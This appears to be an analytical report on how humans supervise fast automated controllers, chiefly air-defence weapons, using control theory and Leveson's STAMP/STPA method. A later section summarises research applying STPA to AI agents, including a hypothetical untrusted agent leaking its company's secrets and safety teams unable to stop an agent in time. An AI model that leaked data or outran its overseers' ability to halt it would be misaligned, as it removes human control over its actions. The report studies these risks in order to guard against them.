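# Human Supervision of Automated Controllers: Safety Control Structures and Meaningful Human Control in AI-Enabled Defence

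## The question and the basic terms

Under human supervision, an automated controller acts on a process by itself, while a person keeps the authority to set, stop or override it. Autopilots and many weapons work this way. Air defence, the work of detecting and shooting down aircraft, missiles and shells, is one of the most widespread military cases. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how people and machines share that work, estimates that 89 states operate air defence systems of this kind. The open question is whether the supervisor can still enforce a safety constraint (a condition the system must never violate, such as "no engagement of friendly aircraft") when the machine works faster than anyone can check it.

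An officer supervising C-RAM, the US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, at a base under mortar fire may have only seconds to stop it from firing on a friendly helicopter. When radar detects an object, software calculates its path, opens a track (the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, course and presumed identity) and points the gun. Unless the officer intervenes, the gun will shortly fire hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds. If the object is a friendly helicopter, the officer has to see that the track is wrong, trust that judgement over the machine's output and press the right control before the gun fires. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a former C-RAM operator as saying that even authorising fire "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to".

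Some writers would call this gun automated and others autonomous. Bode and Watts use "automated" for functions that run through a fixed sequence and "autonomous" for functions in which sensor input determines which of several actions follows. They find that both burden the supervisor in the same way, by making the system more complex, so this report uses "automated" for both.

### How a control loop works

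A household thermostat is a simple example of what engineers call a control loop, a cycle of measurement, comparison, command and effect. Someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees. A sensor registers 17, and the thermostat compares this with the setting and switches the heater on. The sensor keeps measuring, and the thermostat switches the heater off at 20. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the cycle starts again. The controller is the person, machine or organisation that does the comparing and commanding. The controlled process is what the controller acts on, and feedback is the information that returns from the process to the controller.

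Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, the book that sets out the accident model STAMP, lists four conditions for controlling anything and credits them to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby:

- **A goal.** For the thermostat, this is the set temperature. For a safety controller, it is the constraint.
- **A means of action.** The controller must be able to change the state of the process, here through the heater switch.
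- **A process model.** The controller must hold some picture of the state of the process and of how that state can change. The thermostat's picture is tiny: the current temperature, the set temperature, and perhaps a rule or two about how heating changes one into the other.
- **Feedback.** The controller must be able to find out what state the process is in, here through the sensor.

If any one of these is missing, control is lost. For example, a thermostat disconnected from its heater can still register the cold, but it can't warm the room.

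The need for a model is the least obvious of the four. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, explains the underlying idea with a map. If three towns form an equilateral triangle, so do their dots on an accurate map, because the map preserves the relations between places. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, later proved that, under very broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the system it regulates in this sense. The theorem is about ideal regulators, and many working controllers work with cruder models. The practical case for the condition comes from accidents in which a command would have been correct if the controller's model had been accurate. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing that the car-deck doors were shut. The software of the Mars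 Polar Lander registered sensor noise as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the lander was still above the surface.

Leveson distinguishes three delays in any control loop. The actuator may respond late to a command, the process may respond late to the actuator, and the sensor may deliver readings only at intervals. In a heating system, these delays cause mild discomfort. A control that has to prevent a loss can tolerate far less delay, because detection, measurement, diagnosis and response must all finish before the loss occurs. In air defence, the available time is the decision window, which runs from the first usable information about a track to the last moment at which a decision can take effect.

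### One controller above another

The householder who sets the thermostat is also a controller, whose controlled process consists of the thermostat, the heater and the room. The four conditions apply at this level too. The householder can set the temperature in advance and let the thermostat run the heater, or can stand beside the heater and switch it off whenever it starts at the wrong moment. The C-RAM officer has to work in roughly the second way.

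In Leveson's account, the same relation repeats at each level of an organisation, with each controller controlled by a higher one. Higher controllers need a broader but less detailed view. A refinery manager needs to know how well trained the staff are and how well they maintain the safety equipment, while the chief executive of the oil company needs less detail about any one refinery and a broader view of all of them. A supervisor of an automated weapon must also consider the software's own process model. The officer needs a picture of the sky and some idea of the picture the software is using.

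One reason to put a machine in between is to reduce delay. Leveson describes a common remedy, which is to hand responsibility down to a level that gets its information sooner. The history that Bode and Watts tell fits this pattern. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles shrank the time available to gunners, and in 1967 Egyptian boats armed with low-flying missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. The US Navy responded with Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can detect and fire on incoming missiles by itself. By 2017, manufacturers had produced more than 850 of them for over twenty states. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, argued that artificial intelligence was the only answer to current speeds and reaction times. This kind of delegation speeds up the lower loop, but the person above still sees, judges and acts as slowly as before.

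### In, on and out of the loop

Public discussion of the supervisor's role largely uses three labels. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to approve or stop it.

Specialists disagree on where the boundaries between these terms lie. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use "in the loop" for a user with complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" for one who controls only its planning. By that definition, an officer with a working stop button is in the loop. Bode and Watts call a machine that picks the target and then waits for human approval an on-the-loop system, though under the plain definition given earlier the person is in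 the loop.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the problem goes deeper than loose usage. The best illustration is adaptive cruise control, which slows a car by itself when something appears ahead. The same driver, doing the same things, is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, including steering and choosing to switch the cruise control on or off, but on the loop if the loop is managing speed and distance. Military cases are harder to classify. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside a piloted fighter, whose pilot directs them by calling plays, as in American football. DiNapoli cites James Baker, who holds that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

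Even when everyone agrees on what the loop is, the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" specify only a person's position relative to it. A person who is asleep still counts as on the loop, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as in it. DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should drop the labels and require meaningful human control, that is, control that is substantial and not merely nominal.

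Dropping the labels altogether probably goes too far, because they usefully record what happens when the person does nothing. An in-the-loop system does not fire without the person's approval, while an on-the-loop system fires unless the person stops it. Cowen and Williams, who work for a military contractor, call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception. They favour consent because it keeps the operator engaged, but they exempt situations with almost no time to act, which are the ones where the operator most needs help. The labels also don't show how much control the person has. An on-the-loop supervisor with ten minutes and a clear picture of the situation may have much more control than an in-the-loop supervisor with four seconds and little information.

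### An engagement from detection to assessment

An engagement is the use of a weapon against one track. It has six steps, and the machine does much of the work in each.

1. **Detect.** A search radar picks up an object.
2. **Track.** Radar and software calculate its trajectory and velocity and keep the record current.
3. **Identify.** The system compares the track with its approved engagement zones, which rest on data about civilian flight paths and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also use an electronic friend-or-foe check. The operators consult their rules of engagement, the orders on when they may fire, and the crew or the software reaches a judgement on whether the object is a threat.
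4. **Assign a weapon.** If there are several threats, the command module ranks them by parameters that people programmed beforehand, and the system matches a weapon to the target.
5. **Engage.** The launcher releases a missile, or the gun fires.
6. **Assess.** Sensors show whether the target is gone, and if it is not, the question of firing comes up again.

Bode and Watts name two modes of operation, manual and automatic. Under "automatic" they put both the machine that waits for approval and the machine that fires unless somebody vetoes it. Since those two have opposite defaults, the machine that chooses and then waits deserves a name of its own, semi-automatic. The division of work then looks roughly like this, though individual systems differ:

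| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine supplies data, operator judges | Machine classifies, operator can question it | Machine classifies |
| Assign a weapon | Operator chooses, perhaps from a suggested list | Machine chooses | Machine chooses |
| Engage | Operator orders the launch | Machine waits for approval | Machine fires unless the operator stops it |
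| Assess | Operator judges the result from sensor data | Machine reports, operator approves any further shot | Machine can continue within its programmed parameters |

The top two rows are the same in all three modes. In manual mode, the officer makes every important decision personally but still relies on a picture produced by radar and software. Switching to manual gives the officer more authority over the weapon but no second source of information about the sky, so it does not correct a track that has the wrong identity.

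The columns also overlap. Bode and Watts observe that when the officer must approve a target but the system is running at machine speed, the approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit. The officer can accept or reject the target but has no time to examine the case.

### The argument against the supervisor

These pieces add up to an argument that supervision of this sort cannot do its job:

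1. A controller can enforce a safety constraint only if it has a goal, a means of action, a process model and feedback, and only if it acts before the violation.
2. Supervisors of fast automated systems often lack the feedback or the time.
3. Checking individual decisions is the only way a higher layer can enforce a constraint.

Therefore such supervisors cannot enforce it.

The opening premise is close to a definition of control. People can reasonably dispute how good the process model has to be, which depends on the constraint. To keep friendly aircraft safe, an officer has to know which tracks are friendly but does not have to know how the radar filters its signals, unless the filtering produces a false track.

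Premise 2 is an empirical claim and needs evidence. Bode and Watts point out that the usual descriptions of the operator's role assume that operators know enough about the situation to make a real judgement, and that they understand how the command module selects and ranks threats well enough to question its choices. Their catalogue of 28 systems and close study of five incidents in which air defences shot down civilian or friendly military aircraft suggest that neither assumption always holds. However, the incidents were chosen because they were failures. They are good evidence that supervision can break down, but not of how often it does, so the word "often" still needs support. The conclusion also applies only to supervisors who lack the feedback or the time, and not to an officer with several minutes and a reliable identification.

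People tend to leave premise 3 unstated, but the conclusion fails without it. The other two premises show only that a hurried or ill-informed supervisor cannot enforce the constraint by judging engagements one at a time. The householder does not control the heating that way. Leveson notes that enforcing a constraint need not involve a human or automated controller, and gives the example of a high-power outlet behind a door, with the circuit running through the door. Opening the door breaks the circuit, whether or not anyone notices the hand reaching in.

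An air-defence commander has something comparable in preset limits, which are restrictions on area, duration or target type that people fix before operation and the machine enforces. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a critic of automated weapons, judged that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control because they work within tight parameters, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. Bode and Watts object that parameters set by people can still have unpredictable results in practice. The objection is sound, because whoever sets a limit is also a controller and needs a process model that covers what the machine will do within the limit and who else might be there. For example, restricting a weapon to one area of sky does not protect a friendly helicopter that flies into that area.

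## Safety as the enforcement of constraints by layers of controllers

The software that aims a weapon, the officer who watches it fire and the person who sets its limits all control it, at different levels and speeds. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains how controllers at several levels together keep a system safe, and how a system can become dangerous even when every part works.

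### Why safety belongs to the whole system

Engineers traditionally explain an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a steel tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall gives way under pressure, and flying fragments injure a worker. To prevent such accidents, engineers make each part more reliable or put barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept that this approach worked well enough for the electromechanical systems of the past, but argue that accidents now also happen when no part has failed.

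In one of their examples, some US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and a pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the weapons software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed the plan, and the software had done what its designers intended.

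Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Engineers can find an aircraft's weight by adding up the weights of its parts, but they cannot assess its safety this way because a part that is harmless in one arrangement can be lethal in another. An air defence system may shoot down a friendly helicopter even though its radar, classification program and launcher all meet their specifications. STAMP treats component failure as one of several causes of accidents.

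In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. This claim is so broad that it is hard to test, because any loss shows that someone or something did not enforce a constraint. It makes more sense to judge STAMP as a way of looking for causes, by whether its users find dangers that others miss.

### The three constructs

The safety constraint is the most basic of STAMP's three constructs. Leveson follows one through the design of a chemical reactor whose temperature must stay below a certain level. The designers choose a condenser to cool the reactor, so water must flow into the condenser whenever the plant adds catalyst. They then choose software to work the valves, so the software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. Each design decision turns a broad constraint into a narrower one, and someone or something must be responsible for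 that narrower constraint.

The hierarchical safety control structure divides this responsibility among controllers, from legislature to machine. Each level constrains the level below and receives feedback from it. Leveson draws two hierarchies side by side, one for the organisations that develop a system and one for those that operate it, with communication channels between them. An aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what its safety analysis assumed about operating conditions, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs in service. For an air defence system, one such assumption might be that every friendly aircraft carries a working transponder, the radio that answers an electronic friend-or-foe check.

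Control can break down at any level when nobody is responsible for a constraint, a controller gives a bad command, the level below does not carry out a good one, or feedback does not reach the controller. For example, an operations manager may write dangerous procedures, or safe ones that staff ignore, and may have no feedback channel for discovering either problem.

The last concept is the process model, the picture a controller holds of what it controls. Developers need process models as much as operators do. A typing error in the data used by the steering software caused the loss of a Titan rocket and the Milstar satellite it was carrying. Leveson partly blames the developers' picture of their own testing. Each developer thought someone else was testing the software with the actual flight data, but nobody was.

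### Rasmussen's layers and the drift towards the boundary

Leveson acknowledges the influence of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run hazardous plants. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Rasmussen drew risk management as a stack of levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its managers, its staff, and the work itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down through the levels, and reports pass up. Rasmussen complained that a different academic discipline studied each level, so hardly anyone studied how they worked together.

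The same paper contains an influential account of how organisations become unsafe without anyone intending it. Rasmussen pictured everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to push it towards the boundary of safe operation. Where a plant has several layers of protection, crossing one has no visible effect, so nobody notices how little margin is left. Eventually an ordinary slip causes a disaster, and investigators find that the person who made it was working much as everyone else did.

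An air-defence crew could drift in this way. Suppose the crew at first phones an air traffic unit about every doubtful track. After several hundred calls that change nothing, they phone only about the strangest tracks. Headquarters, pleased with the record, cuts the night shift from three people to two and lets the system run in automatic mode for longer. Each change saves effort or money, and nothing goes wrong for months.

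Rasmussen thought that campaigns for more careful behaviour would have to counter these pressures indefinitely. He preferred to make the boundary visible and give people opportunities to learn to cope near it. Leveson addresses the same concern in STAMP, which requires a control structure to keep enforcing its constraints as people, equipment and goals change. This is harder when organisations update parts of a system at different rates. In the 1994 shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, for instance, the fighters had newer radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones.

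### Slow feedback and where responsibility should sit

Feedback generally gets slower towards the top of a control structure, because each level has to wait for the one below to collect and pass on its information. In air defence, radar returns reach the software almost at once. The officer sees them after the software has turned them into tracks. Headquarters reads a report after the engagement, and a legislature may hear nothing until an inquiry. Commands are slow too. Leveson notes that standards can take years to develop or change, and may lag behind the technology they are supposed to govern.

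Accuracy matters in feedback as well as speed. Leveson's control structure for Ontario's drinking-water system includes both a measurement of leftover chlorine, which gives a quick sign of possible contamination, and laboratory analysis of water samples, which is slower but more accurate. An air-defence system likewise needs rapid checks on individual tracks and slower studies of how often its classifications are wrong.

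Leveson says that when decisions are delegated to reduce delay, the higher level must spell out the values that should guide them, communicate those values downwards, assess how particular decisions affect those values, and collect feedback on the results. The investigations into the Milstar, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander losses all cited a poor transition from "oversight" (prescribing how work is done) to "insight" (setting objectives and monitoring them).

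Leveson requires only that the structure as a whole assign every responsibility to someone suited to it. The highest level need not carry the most responsibility. A company's managers directly control design and operations, so they are usually in the best position to keep a product safe. Government has to step in when companies can't or won't do so.

In air defence, this suggests assigning each decision to a level with enough time to make it. Headquarters is much too slow to veto a shot, but it has weeks to decide where and when the system may fire without approval. The officer, who sits between headquarters and the system, knows more about the immediate situation than headquarters but has far less time than the decision may need.

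### The four steps of STPA on an invented battery

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for applying STAMP before an accident. A hypothetical missile battery that defends an airbase can illustrate its four steps. An automated fire controller tracks approaching objects, classifies them, announces its next target and fires after a short countdown. An officer can veto the shot by pressing "hold", which stops the launcher from firing until the officer releases the hold. The hold cannot recall a missile already in the air. A distant headquarters writes the rules for both the officer and the fire controller.

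The first step is to define losses, hazards and constraints. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Separating the two keeps the analysis focused on what designers and operators can control. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can't control the wind but can control whether radioactive material escapes. Each hazard is then restated as a constraint, which is a condition the system must meet to prevent that hazard.

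| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| People aboard a friendly or civilian aircraft die | *Wrongful engagement:* the battery engages a friendly or civilian aircraft | The battery must not engage friendly or civilian aircraft |
| An attack kills people at the airbase | *Missed attack:* the battery does not engage an attacking missile in time to stop it | The battery must engage attacking missiles in time to stop them |

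"The officer is distracted" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong in the hazard column. Analysts who start from causes they already have in mind tend to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. One such constraint here is that the battery must detect a wrongful engagement and break it off before impact. The invented battery cannot do this, so the analysis has exposed a weakness before anyone has drawn a diagram.

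The two constraints in the table also conflict, because every hold that might save a helicopter gives a real missile more time to arrive.

The second step is to model the control structure. The model shows who can command whom and what information comes back. It does not imply that anyone obeys the commands or that the information is right.

| Controller | Acts on | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
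| Headquarters | Officer and fire controller | Rules of engagement, flight corridors, permission to use automatic mode | Reports after engagements and exercises |
| Officer | Fire controller | Hold, release, choice of mode | Tracks and their classifications, announced targets, equipment status |
| Automated fire controller | Launcher and missiles | Aim, fire | Radar returns, friend-or-foe replies, launcher status |

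Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. The battery's officer is responsible for stopping wrongful engagements, and so has to know which track the machine will fire at, whether that track is friendly, and whether a hold can still take effect. The officer has the authority to veto a shot, but the display doesn't provide enough information to use that authority well. It shows the announced target, but the only information it gives about the track's identity is the machine's own classification, which the officer is supposed to check. It also has no countdown to show whether a hold can still take effect.

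**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analysts ask how it could lead to a hazard by being absent, present, mistimed or of the wrong duration. For the officer's hold, the answers include these:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The officer does not press hold when the announced target is a friendly helicopter | Wrongful engagement |
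| Given | The officer presses hold when the announced target is an attacking missile | Missed attack |
| Wrong time | The officer presses hold for a friendly helicopter after the missile has left the launcher | Wrongful engagement |
| Wrong duration | The officer keeps the hold on after the helicopter has gone, while an attacking missile approaches | Missed attack |

The late hold is the easiest of these to overlook. The officer understands the situation, judges it correctly and presses the right control, but too late. An inspector who checked only whether the officer had identified the helicopter would find nothing wrong.

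**Step 4: write loss scenarios.** A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action might happen. Here is one for the late hold.

Each morning, headquarters sends the battery a list of flight corridors for friendly aircraft, and the crew loads it into the fire controller. One afternoon, a medical helicopter carrying a wounded soldier takes a direct route outside the corridors. The pilot tells headquarters, but it has no procedure for sending changes to the battery before the next morning. A ridge blocks the helicopter's friend-or-foe reply. Under the fire controller's specification, any low object that approaches outside a corridor without a friendly reply is hostile, so the controller announces the helicopter as its target.

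The officer notices that the track is slow for a missile and suspects a mistake. However, in a recent exercise another officer held fire on what turned out to be an attacking drone, and headquarters has since ordered officers to confirm by telephone before they press hold. The officer phones, headquarters confirms that the aircraft is friendly, and the officer presses hold. By then the missile is in the air, and it kills everyone aboard the helicopter.

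Every component met its specification, and every person followed the rules. The telephone call used up the time, so faster officers would help very little, though an investigator who looked only at the last few moments might recommend them. Headquarters could instead send route changes to the battery at once, or tell officers to press hold first and phone afterwards. Designers could add a countdown to the display and a way to destroy a missile in flight. The analysts would then have to repeat the steps on the new design, because holding first makes a missed attack more likely.

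A full analysis would contain many such scenarios. In some, a correct command would have no effect, such as when the officer presses the hold button in time but a faulty cable fails to transmit the signal.

### Comparisons with older hazard analyses

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the many comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. They add that it took much less time and money. But they are describing their own method, they give no figures, and they deliberately left references out of their handbook.

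Eight years later, Leveson is more cautious in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). The paper compares STPA with HAZOP, the hazard and operability study common in the chemical industry. In a HAZOP, a team works through a plant's design and asks what would happen if a condition such as flow or pressure deviated from what was intended. Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons of the two methods have been made. In many of the published ones, experienced HAZOP teams competed with people who were new to STPA, and the systems they analysed were often very simple.

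Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the best comparison of HAZOP and STPA so far. Before the plant opened, a qualified HAZOP team analysed its carbon dioxide removal system, which had both automated and human controls, and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had missed one contributing factor, the need for a seal gas supply valve to close when another unit, the methanator, shut down. An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. Both teams included specialists with more than ten years' experience of their method. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and spent less than half the time, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrective actions.

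The result is impressive, especially given the blinding. The HAZOP team also tended to overlook problems such as missing feedback, conflicting commands from several controllers and operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation. A supervisor of an automated weapon would most want an analyst to find these problems.

However, the study covers only one plant, and the choice of plant favours STPA. The researchers used a system in which HAZOP had already missed something important, so only STPA could win on that point. A fairer design would select systems at random, or include some that had an accident after an STPA team had analysed them. Leveson's account also omits how many recommendations the STPA team made and how many were useless. The study is good evidence that STPA can find dangers of this kind that competent HAZOP teams miss, but weak evidence of how often it does.

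### Criticisms and replies

STPA produces no probabilities, which bothers people who have to decide where to spend money. Leveson and Thomas reply that a probability of failure makes sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, and that software and people don't follow one. Software doesn't wear out, and it does the same wrong thing every time the same conditions arise. They also cite estimates that proved wrong, such as a manufacturer's calculation that a cell in one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Leveson's 2026 paper goes further and defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, with no reference to probability.

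The reply is persuasive about software and less so about people. Researchers can put a hundred officers in a simulator and count how many stop a wrongful engagement. The result will depend on the workload, the display and the officers' training, but it will still be useful. Analysts can use STPA to rank scenarios by how serious the resulting losses would be, but they can't use it to estimate whether the telephone rule or the blocked transponder is more likely to kill someone this year, or how often supervisors of automated weapons lack the information or time they need. The previous section's argument against supervision depends on how often that happens.

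Another common complaint is that STPA takes too much effort. Even the invented battery has three controllers with about eight commands between them, and analysts must ask four questions about each command and possibly write several scenarios. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, answers that analysts can begin with the most serious losses and stop when the remaining ones matter less. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with a coarse model and adding detail only where it is needed. It is doubtful, given these points and the small team at the fertiliser plant, that STPA takes more effort than other thorough methods. It surely takes more than an informal discussion, which may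 be the real alternative in many organisations.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, say that different analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They defend the method because it makes these judgements open to inspection. Each scenario traces back to a control action, a hazard and a loss, so a critic can see where a disagreement begins. Leveson responds mainly by calling for trained analysts and more research. This is a significant concession, because if inexperienced teams explain the poor results in some comparisons, a commander who commissions an STPA needs to know how good the team is, and the finished document may not show this.

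### STPA applied to AI systems

Several researchers have used STPA on AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Mylius started from a published sketch of an argument that an AI company could safely use an untrusted agent for its own research. The danger was that the agent might leak the company's secrets. Using STPA's four steps, Mylius found causes that the sketch had not made explicit, many of them in the organisation around the agent. For example, staff might delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure, or might lack the authority to insist on it. The exercise shows that STPA can be applied to such cases. It does not show how much STPA would improve on a company's actual precautions, because the sketch was not meant to be complete and Mylius analysed no real system.

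Late commands are as much a problem in this work as they are for the battery. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, suggest that mistimed commands and commands of the wrong duration could be particularly hard to deal with when an AI system works faster than the person in charge of it. That person may have to act on predictions instead of waiting for feedback, and the predictions may be poor because the system is complex and fast. Carlucci and colleagues, who studied a generic company with an AI agent writing its code, identified a similar case in which a safety team correctly decides to stop the agent, but internal approval comes too late to prevent the harm, as it could for the officer on the telephone to headquarters.

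Barrett and colleagues' main product is a table that links features of AI systems to the points in a control loop where those features could cause trouble. It covers only the simplest arrangement, a human controller directly above a system that contains AI, and only while the system is in operation. It leaves out higher levels of management and automated controllers that stand between the person and the process, the two features that matter most in the battery. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats and found it straightforward to use, but they did not compare it with any other method.

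Carlucci and colleagues also examined the higher levels, combining STPA with two related methods. One of these, STECA, searches early plans for missing controllers and missing feedback. They applied STECA to AI companies' published safety frameworks, along with regulations and other public material, and recorded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents named no person or team to carry out four control actions, including pausing or restricting an AI system's use, although they did name someone who could expand its use. Companies may well have assigned these jobs privately, so the gaps in the public record may not exist in practice.

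The researchers used the other method, FRAM, to look for ways a control structure that works as intended can deteriorate through ordinary use, much as Rasmussen described. Exceptions to the rules could accumulate, staff could remove alarms that had never caught anything, and the work to review could grow while the number of reviewers stayed the same. Because the same pressures act on every safeguard, all of them could weaken together, and a company that counted on several independent protections would have less protection than it thought. STPA on its own could miss this, since it starts from the control structure as designed. The researchers had no operational data to check whether such drift is happening. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered.

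de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a system in actual use. A Dutch city has software that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and recommends whether an applicant qualifies, and a caseworker makes the decision. The city describes the software in a public register of algorithms. The researchers wanted to know how much of the control structure an outsider could reconstruct from the register, and they worked with eight people: four from the city, two from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of the eight annotated a draft map of the system, and the researchers merged the results and carried out the STPA themselves.

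The participants filled in parts of the structure that the register left out. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve the software, and the campaigners added further routes for complaints. People with different jobs noticed different gaps, which partly answers the worry that STPA depends on the analyst. The ombudsman's staff contributed least. They doubted that a map of the system helped much in understanding what happens to the citizen, and one of them remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on it.

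The resulting scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers did not show that anyone had wrongly lost benefits. They did find that important feedback was missing. The register recorded that the city had assessed the software's effects on fundamental rights, but not what the assessment had found. The researchers obtained the assessment, where the answer to a question about error rates was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without a count of errors, neither the caseworkers nor their managers can tell how far to trust a recommendation. The register stresses that the caseworker has the final say, but does not state how much time the caseworker has. A participant from a civil society organisation suggested that anyone who disagrees with the software might have to write a report justifying their decision.

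## What the supervisor can know

The display at the invented missile battery gave the officer no information about a track's identity except the fire controller's own classification. If real supervisors are often in that position, the part of premise 2 about information is true.

Leveson observes that anyone who supervises automation needs two process models, one of the process the automation controls and one of the automation itself. Boardman and McNeish draw the same distinction in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Their six dimensions of human control, which come from NATO research, include separate entries for understanding the situation, understanding the system and predicting what the system will do.

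### Situation awareness and missing feedback

Researchers call a person's grasp of a situation "situation awareness". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on people working with AI in military operations, uses the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. At the battery, an officer perceives a slow, low track outside the flight corridors, comprehends that it may be a helicopter, and projects where it will be half a minute later and what the fire controller will have done about it by then. An officer can succeed at one level and fail at the next. For example, they may see the track clearly but not know that medical helicopters sometimes fly that way.

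The National Academies cite a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. A count of positive findings does not show how strongly the two are linked, but it would be surprising if they were not linked at all.

Automation can weaken the supervisor's understanding of the outside world by compensating for a problem without reporting it. Cowen and Williams give the example of an uncrewed boat whose software increases engine power to hold its position. The cause may be a strong current or seaweed around the propeller. Unless the software reports the extra power, the operator sees a boat in the right place and has no reason to look for seaweed until the engine reaches its limit. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same effect in factories decades earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She called it "camouflage". Automatic control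 cancels out each small deviation, so nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control.

Supervisors can also stop checking readings they don't expect to change. Pilots of older aircraft learned to scan a set of basic instruments in a regular pattern. Leveson reports that some pilots of the Airbus A320, a highly automated airliner, instead look where they expect the automation to change something, and may leave other readings unchecked for a long time. In older cockpits, most pilot errors were wrong actions, which pilots tended to notice because they checked the results. With advanced automation, pilots more often err by failing to act, which is harder to notice because they have no action of their own to check.

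### Mode confusion

Supervisors often have a mistaken picture of the automation's modes. A mode is one of several mutually exclusive sets of behaviours, such as "climb" or "descend" on an autopilot. The same input can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the supervisor believes the system is in one mode but it is in another.

Leveson describes a probable case in the crash of an A320. The crew had set the autopilot to descend at a chosen angle. To follow a heading from air traffic control, they apparently changed the steering mode with a switch that also changed the descent mode from angle to speed. They entered 33, meaning 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot applied it as 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended far too steeply and hit a mountain.

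Experience does not always prevent this sort of mistake. In a simulator study that Leveson cites, Sarter and Woods found that experienced A320 pilots did not know that if they changed the runway after programming the approach, the software would delete all the altitude and speed limits they had entered. Pilots often make such changes just before landing, when they are busiest.

The most dangerous confusion at the battery would be between semi-automatic and automatic mode. Someone who wrongly believes the launcher is waiting for approval could identify the helicopter correctly, do nothing, and let the battery shoot it down.

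Leveson doubts that asking for fewer modes is realistic, since designers add many of them for precision or efficiency, or because customers want them. Accidents happen most often during mode changes, especially between normal and abnormal operation, so Leveson recommends stricter design rules for those changes. An obvious first step would be a large, permanent indicator showing who has to act before the weapon fires.

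### What a "hostile" label is worth

Suppose the officer knows the mode and has a working display, but sees only the classifier's label. How much can the officer learn from that label?

Suppose 1,001 aircraft pass through the battery's area, of which one is hostile and 1,000 are friendly. The classifier labels 99% of hostile aircraft "hostile" (its hit rate), but also gives that label to 1% of friendly aircraft (its false-alarm rate). On average it will produce 0.99 correct "hostile" labels and 10 false ones, so the chance that any one "hostile" label is right is 0.99 divided by 10.99, or about 9%. The classifier is performing as its test results would suggest, but there are so many friendly aircraft that false alarms outnumber the one real threat.

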